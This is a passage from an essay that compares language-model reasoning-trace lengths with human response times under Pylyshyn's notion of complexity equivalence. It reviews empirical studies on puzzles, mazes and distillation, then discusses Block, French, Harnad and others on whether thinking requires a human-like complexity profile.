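Averaging removes the noise from distracted readers and slow clicks. It doesn't create a correlation by itself. When Davidson put the pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. In the PNAS study, the correlation probably rises from 0.57 within tasks to 0.97 between tasks partly because averages for whole tasks contain less noise, and because an ARC puzzle differs more from a sum than one sum does from another. The higher figures are good evidence that people and models find the same kinds of problem hard, but they are little help in judging how closely the two agree on a particular problem.

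Davidson also had three people read 200 summaries of the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases when the slurs were the same and in 78% when they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. This suggests that the model checks the most important feature first and considers the others if that one doesn't decide the matter. People may do the same, which would fit their longer times, but the experiment didn't record which parts of the posts they looked at. Davidson doesn't claim that people and models decide by the same internal process.

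### The slope and the form of the function

For Pylyshyn, two processes are complexity equivalent if the resources they use grow in the same form, apart from a linear transform. A correlation alone can't establish this. Hu and Wang, Arthur and Davidson all correlate the logarithms of times and token counts. Logarithms prevent a few very long traces from dominating the result, but they also hide differences in growth. Suppose that a person's steps increase as n and a model's as n². Since

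log n² = 2 log n

the two sets of logarithms lie exactly on a straight line, and r is 1. The same happens with n³ or any other positive power. The power appears only in the slope of the line, which r leaves out.

In the table-lookup example, the linear scan and the emulation on a Turing machine have profiles of different orders, yet the correlation between the logarithms of their step counts is 0.99999 for tables of 10, 100 and 1,000 entries. The difference shows in the slope, which is 1.98. The correlation can also be high without logarithms. For n from 1 to 10, the correlation between n and n² is 0.97, as high as the correlation between tasks in the PNAS study.

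In Davidson's results, the token counts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 9B both correlated with people's times at between 0.85 and 0.93 across the 28 combinations of slurs, but Qwen's token count rose much more steeply. When both posts had the same slur, people took 1.31 times as long, Gemini wrote 1.51 times as many tokens (roughly 1.31 to the power of 1.5), and Qwen wrote 4.06 times as many (roughly 1.31 to the power of 5). People's times also had a single peak, while the token counts of five of the six models departed significantly from a single-peaked distribution, with many short traces, many long ones and fewer in between.

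The slope between logarithms can also mislead, because people's times include a fixed part for reading and responding. On the serial account of Sternberg's experiment, going from one digit to six multiplies the comparisons by six but raises the total time only from 435 to 625 milliseconds. The slope between the logarithms is then about 0.2, even though each comparison adds the same amount of time. Davidson found that 1% more tokens went with 0.09% to 0.28% more human time. Those small slopes could mean that the models' effort grows faster than people's, or that people spend most of their time reading the posts.

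Pylyshyn's linear transform allows for a constant term, so a better test would plot human reaction times against token counts on ordinary scales and check whether the points follow a single straight line. No single arithmetic comparison from Hu and Wang can provide this test, because each has only an easier and a harder level, and a straight line fits any two points. A straight line across problems also wouldn't show that the same relationship holds within a problem. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that models write more on a given problem when they get it wrong, whereas people spend less time on it.

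An experimenter could instead give people and models sums of two to eight numbers, and measure how much each extra number adds to response time and trace length. If every number added two seconds for people and 30 tokens for a model, the two profiles would have the same form, regardless of the time people took to read the problem or the minimum length of a trace. If the model went back over all the earlier numbers each time it added a new one, each number would add more tokens than the last. Response time and trace length would still be very highly correlated, but the profiles would differ in form, which is what matters for Pylyshyn's test.

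## Whether longer reasoning traces mean more work on harder problems

People's reaction times are only an indirect measure of how much work a problem requires. For some problems, researchers can calculate that work and compare it with the length of a trace. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) did this in *Performative Thinking?* with mazes and a search procedure called A* ("A star").

A* finds a shortest route through a grid. For every cell it reaches, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the number still to go. The estimate in this study ignores walls and counts only the rows and columns between the cell and the goal. A* explores the cell with the lowest total next. Suppose the goal is four cells to the right of the start. The cell to the right of the start has a total of 1 + 3 = 4, and the cell to the left has a total of 1 + 5 = 6. A* goes right, and tries the left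 only if walls block the direct route. The more the estimate falls short because of walls, the more cells A* explores, and the longer a log of its operations becomes.

The researchers generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two points. They trained a transformer from scratch to read a maze, write out A*'s log and give the route. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the transformer found a correct route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A*'s logs were longer.

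The model did much worse on 100 grids with no walls, where it produced a valid route only 5 times. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes from a generator with a different style, the length of its traces was unrelated to the length of A*'s logs. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how similar a problem is to the training problems, not on how much computation it needs.

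The experiment shows that even if a model learns from traces whose length perfectly matches the difficulty of every training problem, its own traces may not match the difficulty of unfamiliar problems. The empty grids are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model failed on 95 of them, so its traces mostly show how long it wrote without finding a route. The researchers also judged those traces by whether they were about as long as A*'s logs. A model that always wrote twice as much as A* would fail that test, even though it would have the same complexity profile as A* by Pylyshyn's standard.

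This transformer may also be a poor guide to reasoning models. It has about 380 million weights and was trained on only one kind of maze, purely by imitation, without the rewards for correct answers used to train most reasoning models. Palod and colleagues reply that such rewards usually depend only on the answer, so nothing forces the trace to fit the problem. But if extra steps make a correct answer more likely on hard problems, rewarding correct answers will also favour longer traces on those problems.

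### How many tokens a task requires

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, three tasks require a reasoning trace that grows with the size of the problem. The simplest, majority, is to decide whether a list of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros.

The proof concerns an idealised transformer in which, wherever we cut the text in two, the first part can affect the next token only through a fixed-length summary and a fixed number of individual tokens. These limits stay the same however long the list is.

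If the summary is three bits long, there are only eight possible summaries. So among nine lists of ten digits, one for each count from zero to eight ones, at least two must have the same summary. Suppose these are the lists with four and five ones, and the same ten digits, six of them ones, are added to the end of both. The totals are then 10 and 11 ones out of 20, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes". But the transformer has the same summary and the same second half in both cases, so it will give the same answer unless the individual tokens it looks up differ.

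The full proof arranges the digits so that those tokens don't reveal it, and keeps the two cases indistinguishable while the transformer writes its trace. Each new token lets the transformer attend to the list again, so in the worst case the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof also assumes that the number of different tokens available for the trace doesn't grow with the list, because otherwise a single token could store any count.

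Researchers tested whether GPT-5.2 reasons longer on harder problems, using inputs of size 5 to 101 and 500 problems of each size. On harder tasks, its accuracy without reasoning soon fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its traces grew roughly linearly with input size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it did not need reasoning, and when reasoning was on, its traces did not keep growing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority problems with 101 digits, but was right only about 75% of the time on the longer lists.

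If real transformers have limits of this kind, their traces must sometimes contribute to the answer. The bound concerns inputs that keep growing, so it doesn't conflict with Vankov and colleagues' finding that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. Nor does the bound show that a model needs every token it writes. When the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 200 words, it was almost perfect on the other two tasks even at size 101. The usual growth in its traces was therefore not strictly necessary at the sizes they tested.

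### Puzzles that become too hard

A model's reasoning traces might also stop getting longer once problems become too hard for it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, reported this using four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

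The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, were given 25 attempts at each puzzle size. As the puzzles grew, the traces at first grew longer while accuracy declined. Near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, the traces became shorter, although most were well below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, and they still failed at about the same size.

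Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, so the models could only score zero.

Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit of 64,000. But he accepted that most models failed before 9 disks, where the solution would take only about 5,000 tokens. He suggested they stopped early to avoid a very long answer, as some outputs stated. In a few trials, several models wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. This shows they could produce the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but not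 that they could carry it out.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of making m correct moves in a row is pᵐ:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
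| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44% |

A model that follows the right algorithm with an occasional slip would therefore also seem to collapse quite suddenly. This weakens the argument from falling accuracy, but it doesn't explain the shorter traces, since a model that kept following the algorithm would write more on a larger puzzle. Lawsen's explanation fits better if models shorten their reasoning for the same reason they shorten their answers. Either way, the study shows that these models' traces don't keep growing as the problems get harder.

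The number of moves is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Lawsen notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and add that we can't predict from computational complexity alone which problems will be hard for a model. Palod and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their mazes.

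Newer models fail later and sometimes in a different way. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. In most of their problems, the smallest number of steps is

2 × (blocks on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (target blocks − 1)

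In one problem, the planner has to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16. Moving each of these ten blocks out of the way takes two steps, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 steps. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for this problem. In every set of problems, token use grew linearly with the length of the shortest plan. Failed attempts tended to have long traces, so the shortening that Shojaee and colleagues found is not a general property of reasoning models.

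Bohnet and colleagues take the straight line as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. A summary of one trace supports this, since it lists the blocks above each target and then the moves. But a trace that contains a draft of the plan will be longer when the plan is longer, however the model arrived at it. The problem also lists the blocks' positions in scrambled order, and the researchers can't explain how the model finds the right ones without searching the whole list. If it finds them within single passes through its layers, trace length doesn't measure that part of the work.

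In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They found that accuracy still fell sharply on some puzzles beyond a certain size, and that longer traces did not reliably improve the answers. They interpret abrupt failure as a sign that a model uses rules of thumb rather than a real algorithm, but the table shows that an algorithm with rare errors can also fail abruptly.

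Access to tools can change whether a model solves a puzzle. Khan and colleagues found that when OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini could only write text, it sometimes said that solvable River Crossing puzzles were impossible. When it could run Python programs, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after its first plan failed in its own simulation and it switched to another. In such cases the trace doesn't fully measure the work, because the program does some of it.

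### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

People and models could match across problems but still differ in how they treat a single problem. To look for such differences, Wang reanalysed the human and model data behind the PNAS study and compared successful with failed attempts.

Comparing the average success with the average failure across all problems would be misleading. Suppose people take 20 seconds when they solve an easy problem and 16 when they fail, and 60 seconds when they solve a hard problem and 48 when they fail. Successful attempts take longer on both problems. But if people solve the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, the average success takes 24 seconds and the average failure about 45, because most failures are on the hard problem. Wang therefore used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline.

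For relational reasoning, the result depended on whether people and models shared the same baselines:

| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grids (ARC) | Successes 27% longer | Failures 26% longer |
| Intuitive reasoning | Successes 11% longer (not significant) | Failures 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning, separate baselines | Successes 52% longer | Successes 36% longer |
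| Relational reasoning, shared baselines | Successes 60% longer | Failures 65% longer |

On the grids, people took longer when they succeeded than when they failed, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Controlling for the number of changes halved the effect of success on people's times. Failed model traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

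The relational results are harder to interpret. With shared baselines, the estimate of how long each problem should take comes mostly from people, who made about 20,000 attempts. If a few problems make every model write a lot without slowing people down, and models often fail on them, the regression attributes the extra length to failure. With separate baselines, it attributes the extra length to the problem. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to show which analysis is more accurate.

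Even on the grids, the data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle. A comparison within a puzzle is therefore between models that solved it and models that didn't. The human data don't identify the participants, so careful people may account for many of the longer, successful attempts. To find out whether extra reasoning helps a particular model, Wang proposes running it many times on the same problem with randomly chosen token limits.

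On the grids, reasoning models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer (correlations between 0.16 and 0.30), but extra effort on a given puzzle went with success in people and with failure in models. The correlation between people's times and trace length therefore doesn't show that people and models spend effort in the same way. One explanation is that people stop when they see little chance of progress, whereas models keep going. An average time for each problem can't reveal this difference, because it combines how hard the problem is with how soon people give up.

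### Copying another model's traces

Palod and colleagues studied imitation in a small model trained only on mazes. Developers also use imitation in distillation, which trains a smaller reasoning model on traces from a larger one. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the smaller models also acquire the larger one's match with human reaction times.

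The researchers compared the larger model, DeepSeek-R1, with six models distilled from it. They also tested the undistilled counterparts of those six models and told these to think step by step. The problems came from six of the tasks in the PNAS study.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |
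| The same six without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |

Distillation made the models more accurate on average but reduced their match with people. Comparing the distilled models only with R1 would be weak evidence, because R1 is much larger. Comparing each distilled model with its counterpart avoids that problem, but the researchers counted the whole response for the counterparts and only the reasoning trace for the distilled models.

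The "Linear Inflation Law" that Hu and colleagues offer as an explanation can't account for the loss. Under this law, distilled models write about 2.44 times as much as their counterparts whatever the problem. Multiplying every trace by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, so the correlation with human times would stay the same. The researchers calculated the multiplier from each model's average tokens and accuracy, which don't show how trace length varied from problem to problem. For the correlation to fall, distillation must have changed which problems had the longer traces.

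They also conclude that a humanlike pattern of effort emerges from training with rewards, not from imitation. The results rule out that a model will acquire the pattern just by learning to write similar traces. But the models without distillation, and DeepSeek-V3, came fairly close to R1, so much of the match must have another source, as Arthur's results also suggested.

### A close match with people and wrong answers

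As the distilled models became more accurate, they matched people less closely. Accuracy and alignment also diverged in *MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), a set of visual puzzles. One puzzle, based on the game Rush Hour, shows a crowded car park where the player has to move other cars so that a red car can leave. Its five difficulty levels require between one and five moves.

Five people solved these puzzles as quickly as they could, with a limit of 30 seconds, and took longer at each higher level. Their average times at the five levels most closely matched the number of tokens used by a version of Gemini 2.5 that received correct pictures of each step towards the solution. A straight line relating the two accounted for 99% of the variation. The figure was 98% for Qwen3-VL, which had seen worked examples with such pictures, but only 68% for Gemini 3, whose token use did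 not rise from level 3 to level 5. Yet Gemini 3 was more accurate than the other two models on the hardest puzzles.

These percentages come from only five averages. By the calculation used for the seven tasks in the PNAS study, the correlation for Gemini 3 could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.99, so its match with people may not be worse. Gemini 2.5 may match people best because puzzles with more moves come with more pictures of the steps, which gave it more to write about. Still, its accuracy shows that a model can spend its tokens in almost the same proportions as people spend their time, yet solve the puzzles less well than a model that doesn't.

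At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average, but its accuracy hardly changed. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with a written list of the cars' positions, sizes and directions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 did about as well as people did with the picture. The models could work out the moves from the list, so their errors on the original puzzles probably came from misreading the picture, which longer traces did not correct.

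## Whether thinking requires a human complexity profile

A language model might still be thinking even if its processing doesn't grow with problem difficulty the way a person's does. That depends on what thinking requires of a system's inner workings. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that inner workings do matter, because a machine could hold a sensible conversation without thinking.

### A machine that looks up its replies

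In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers preparing a machine for an hour-long Turing test. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

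The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible exchanges of just 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a list that stored one exchange on each atom could cover exchanges of only 20 words.

Most of those exchanges are gibberish, and leaving them out would shorten the list a great deal. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which would make 10⁷⁵ exchanges of five sentences (and 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of 100 sentences, his estimate for the full hour). But the judge is free to type gibberish, and the machine needs a sensible reply to that too. Block's second version of the machine gives a better count. It stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could have typed so far, so only the judge's words multiply the possibilities:

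| Vocabulary | Every 100-word exchange | Tree, if the judge types 50 of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 850 words (Basic English, a simplified language) | 10²⁹³ | 10¹⁴⁶ |

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The machine has this capacity but only finds stored text. Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster, so the capacity isn't sufficient for intelligence, and what happens between the question and the answer must matter too. Nobody could build the machine, but this doesn't affect his argument, because a merely possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

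To the objection that every program displays only its programmers' intelligence, Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas a programmer thought of each of the lookup machine's jokes for that exact point in the conversation. He adds in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. The machine therefore lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary, regardless of who wrote the list.

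This rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour and leaves many others open. Block says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles, but admits he can't say much more. In his later chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he answers the charge that he expects machines to work as people do. He objects that the machine's method is unintelligent, and it would be just as unintelligent if no human being had ever existed.

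The programmers could give the machine human response times by making it wait before each reply as long as Aunt Bertha would have. As with the program that prints Sternberg's response times, the delays would be unrelated to how it finds the answer. The machine would have human timing without a human complexity profile. Its failure to think doesn't show that the profile is necessary, though, because it also lacks almost everything else that might matter.

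### Mental states as human psychology describes them

A better case for requiring the human profile comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its pattern of causes and effects. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates it with a toy theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. A functionalist takes out the words "pain" and "worry" and keeps the pattern:

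skin damage → F₁; F₁ → "ouch" and F₂; F₂ → wrinkled brow

To be in pain is then to be in a state that has the role of F₁, whatever the creature is made of. Somebody could easily build a machine with artificial skin and a recorded "ouch" that fits this pattern, so functionalists need a much richer theory. Some take it from common sense and others from scientific psychology, and Block calls the latter view psychofunctionalism.

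Scientific psychology includes details that common sense leaves out. Suppose psychologists established that people check a memorised list one item at a time, and made this part of their account of remembering. If psychofunctionalism is true, a system that checked all the items at once would not be remembering that a 7 was on the list, even if it always gave the right answer. It would be in some other state with similar effects. On this view, complexity profiles can be evidence about whether a system has the same mental states as people, as well as about how it works.

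Eliasmith (2002) also argues in *The Myth of the Turing Machine* that the function a system computes matters less to cognition than the resources the system needs to compute it. He describes two machines that can tell friends from foes. One takes less than a second, while the other takes nearly ten minutes because its basic operations are badly suited to the task. The slower machine may never finish, so in practice it lacks the ability. This is a good reason to include time in a theory of cognition, but it supports only an upper limit on how long a system can take. A machine that recognised every foe in a millisecond would have a very unusual profile and would be better at the task than either of Eliasmith's machines.

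### Martians and multiplication

Block himself thinks psychofunctionalism is too strict. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and read their philosophy journals. Then psychologists from the two planets compare findings and discover that humans and Martians differ as if their designers had made opposite choices. The designs differ in whether they use more memory to save computation or more computation to save memory, and in whether they reason from many axioms with a few rules or from a few axioms with many rules.

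Such differences would show up in complexity profiles. A Martian who had memorised every product up to 1,000 × 1,000 could answer 347 × 286 as quickly as 2 × 3. Block says the Martians would clearly think and have desires, even if "subtle psychological experiments" distinguished them from us, and that denying this would be crude human chauvinism.

A psychofunctionalist could try to widen psychology until it covered Martians too. Block accepts that such a universal psychology would solve the problem, but he doesn't know whether it is possible. Its founders would have to decide which creatures to include before they had a theory of which creatures have minds. This may not rule it out, since other sciences have begun with a rough list of what they study and corrected it later. But a universal psychology would have to leave out whatever humans and Martians didn't share, including the way human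 response times rise with the size of the numbers.

The Martian's arithmetic does show that whether some mental words apply depends on the method used. The Martian remembers the product instead of working it out, and a psychologist would be right to time it to find out which it was doing. A mismatch in complexity profiles can be a good reason to deny that a system is calculating without being a reason to deny that it is thinking.

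Block gives a similar example with two machines that multiply decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block counts the machines as computationally different, but both multiply. The comparison with thinking is limited, since a lookup table with the right products also multiplies, and Block has argued that a lookup table can't think. Still, the example shows that two systems can do the same kind of thing with different programs.

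Turing considered this problem in 1950, pointing out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He asked whether machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought this possibility was a very strong objection to making his test a requirement for thinking, but one we needn't worry about if a machine does pass. On this view, passing the test is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A machine could fail because it added too quickly to seem human, which has little to do with whether it thinks.

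### Which human to match

Anyone who says that thinking requires the human method also has to say which human's method. Adults do simple sums in different ways, and the people in the Belgrade experiment also seemed to differ in how they searched their memories. If thinking about a problem required one particular algorithm, some of these people would not have been thinking.

An average complexity profile may not describe any individual. Adults' average addition times look as if adults count very quickly, but they could come from people who usually remember the answer and occasionally count slowly. If so, a machine that counted that quickly would match the average perfectly while using a method that no adult uses.

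One possible reply, based on Pylyshyn's framework, is that people have different programs but may share an architecture. Thinking would then require the human architecture, which someone who counts to get an answer and someone who remembers it would both have. To test a machine, an experimenter could have it follow several methods in turn and check whether the resources each method used rose as they do in people who use that method.

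This reply answers the argument from different methods if people's architectures really are alike. But Pylyshyn allowed that long practice might turn a slow routine into a new basic operation. In that case an expert and a beginner, or an adult and the child she once was, could have different architectures, and nobody would say the child hadn't been thinking. The reply also doesn't explain why thinking should need this architecture. A shared architecture would explain why people resemble one another, but Block's Martians have a different one, and that doesn't weaken the case for saying they think.

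### Tests that detect a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) argues that the Turing test itself is too closely tied to human beings. He describes a northern island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they decide to certify a flying machine only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, bats and perhaps even seagulls from other islands.

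French's first way of exposing a machine is a timing test. The day before the conversation, the interrogator shows a group of people strings of letters and measures how quickly they decide whether each one is a word. People recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after "dog", because they associate butter with bread. She then gives both candidates the same task and concludes that the human is the one whose times are closer to the group's average. French expected a machine to fail every time, since the strengths of such associations come from a lifetime of experience. Anyone who has baked a cake, for instance, links the steps in the order they happen.

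If this seems unfair, the interrogator can instead ask for ratings of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. French argues that the answers to these ordinary-looking questions depend on the same associations, so no rule could exclude the unfair questions and keep the fair ones. He also imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, and enough questions would reveal this. French (2000) again argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that such questions can detect physical differences between the candidates.

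French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he doubted that failing meant much. He thought intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations below the level of awareness, because people constantly stretch their categories, as when a starving person begins to see shoes as food. However, he saw no reason the network had to be the human one. Similarly, small differences between a computer's complexity profile and ours are evidence that it hasn't lived a human life, which we already knew, rather than evidence that it doesn't think.

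French's claim that only a machine with human experience could pass was weaker. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Critics objected that his program failed on even simple examples. Language models have since learned from far more text, and their surprisal predicts reading times in many languages, so text evidently carries some information about which words people find easy. A program could use that information to decide how long to wait before each answer. Passing French's timing test would then be poor evidence that a program has human experience, and even poorer evidence that it uses a human method.

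### A limit on how fast resources grow

A weaker requirement restricts a system's complexity profile without requiring it to match the human one. Newell and Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly by means that avoid such an explosion. The lookup machine fails this requirement because, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each extra word from the judge multiplies the number of stored replies by 10,000.

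The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this idea in 2007, arguing that a machine that passes a long enough test almost certainly isn't a lookup table, because the table would not fit in the universe. Passing is therefore very strong statistical evidence of intelligence, though not a logical proof. Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, developed the idea further in a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity. He added complexity theorists' distinction between polynomial growth, such as n², and exponential growth. When a conversation grows from 10 words to 100, n² becomes 100 times as large, while the number of possible exchanges becomes 10³⁶⁰ times as large.

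Block first replies that Dennett's proposal supports Block's own view. A limit on resources is a condition on inner processing, so anyone who adopts it has given up the idea that behaviour is enough. Block is right, and Shieber's argument is compatible with this point, since Shieber treats behaviour as evidence about what is inside.

Block also argues that requiring an intelligent system to avoid the combinatorial explosion altogether might exclude humans, because our own methods may only postpone it. But if postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some version of his machine might qualify as intelligent.

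The table above makes the first half of the dilemma hard to believe. Even a tree restricted to Basic English would need far more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe to cover a conversation of 100 words. Block notes that a smaller tree combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as a bored or rambling person, but a patient judge would keep talking until it failed.

Whether a thinker must avoid exponential growth depends on what is growing. Some problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, take exponentially many moves for any solver, so we can't require that a thinker never do an exponential amount of work. But we can require that the resources needed to keep up a conversation not grow exponentially with its length. People meet this condition because their brains stay the same size as they talk.

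Block's remaining objection is harder to dismiss. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Other versions simulate your neurons or use a complete theory of your psychology. None of these needs resources that explode as the conversation goes on, yet Block thinks they arguably don't think, because they manipulate descriptions of you. In Pylyshyn's terms, the psychological version emulates your architecture, and many functionalists would say it thinks for that reason. Block offers only part of an argument against this view. At most, his simulations show that a limit on the growth of resources must be combined with some further condition. They don't support requiring a human complexity profile, because the psychological version could come closest to having one.

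### Explaining people and having a mind

Pylyshyn proposed strong equivalence as a standard for computer models meant to explain human cognition, not as a test of whether a machine thinks. Someone who wants to know how people add needs a model that adds the way they do, not a faster calculator. The examples of Martians and seagulls don't count against this standard.

A student asked the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad whether a mechanical arm with a sucker on the end would fail as a model of a human arm. Harnad replied in *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery* (1996) that the student was talking about matching performance, whereas Pylyshyn wanted to match cognition. Because Pylyshyn takes cognition to be computation, the model has to match exactly at the level of the program, but the hardware makes no difference.

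In *Cohabitation*, Harnad credits Pylyshyn with showing how little mental images explain. If you remember a teacher's name by picturing her, you still have to explain how you found the right picture and recognised the person in it. But Harnad thinks Pylyshyn drew the boundary of cognition in the wrong place. Pylyshyn treated processes that beliefs can't change as part of the architecture, and therefore as not cognitive. Harnad objects that if the brain really rotates something continuously when people compare shapes, there is no reason to deny that this is cognitive. He suggests that we can wait to decide which components to call cognitive until somebody has built a system that does what people do.

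Harnad's own standard for a machine with a mind, given in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), is a robot that can do everything people can do, in the world as well as in words, and that nobody could tell from a person over a lifetime. He illustrates it with nine friends you have known for 40 years who turn out to be artificial. Three have nothing like a brain inside, three have synthetic brains that work like ours, and three are made of the same biological molecules as we are. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none.

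The example is persuasive against requiring a human brain or a human program. Timing still matters, though, because a friend who multiplied six-digit numbers instantly would stand out. Requiring total indistinguishability is therefore open to French's complaint about seagulls. Block's lookup table is another problem. Block argues that a robot could have a finite number of possible sensory inputs, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. Such a robot would pass. Harnad claims only that we have no better evidence about anyone else, not that passing proves the presence of a mind. But if we opened one of the nine friends and found a gigantic table, we would surely have a reason to reconsider whether that friend had a mind.

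Harnad also thinks that a machine's internal workings matter when the aim is to explain people. In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) says that a machine whose builders don't understand it could be a useful tool but couldn't explain human thinking. If several machines succeeded, scientists would choose among them as they choose among theories. Reaction times and errors could help with that choice, which is the role Pylyshyn gave them.

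### What each view looks for in a language model

For a psychofunctionalist, most of the comparisons between people and models are relevant. The correlations between trace length and human response times count a little in favour of shared mental states, and Centaur's superhuman recall of digits counts heavily against them, at least for short-term memory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues may be right that Centaur isn't a general model of the human mind, but that leaves open whether a language model thinks in some other way, as Resnik's aliens might.

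Someone who follows French would give such mismatches little weight and would look at what a model does with concepts. He suggested basing a theory of intelligence in general on the abilities to form categories, learn new concepts, adapt old ones and make analogies. Success on newly invented categories would be good evidence, since a model could have read the answers to familiar questions.

Language models easily meet the requirement about growth. Their weights stay the same however long a conversation lasts. Each new token needs some work for every token before it, so a conversation ten times as long takes at most about 100 times as much computation. But ELIZA also uses very few resources, so meeting the requirement is evidence of thinking only if the system also replies sensibly to almost anything a judge might ask.

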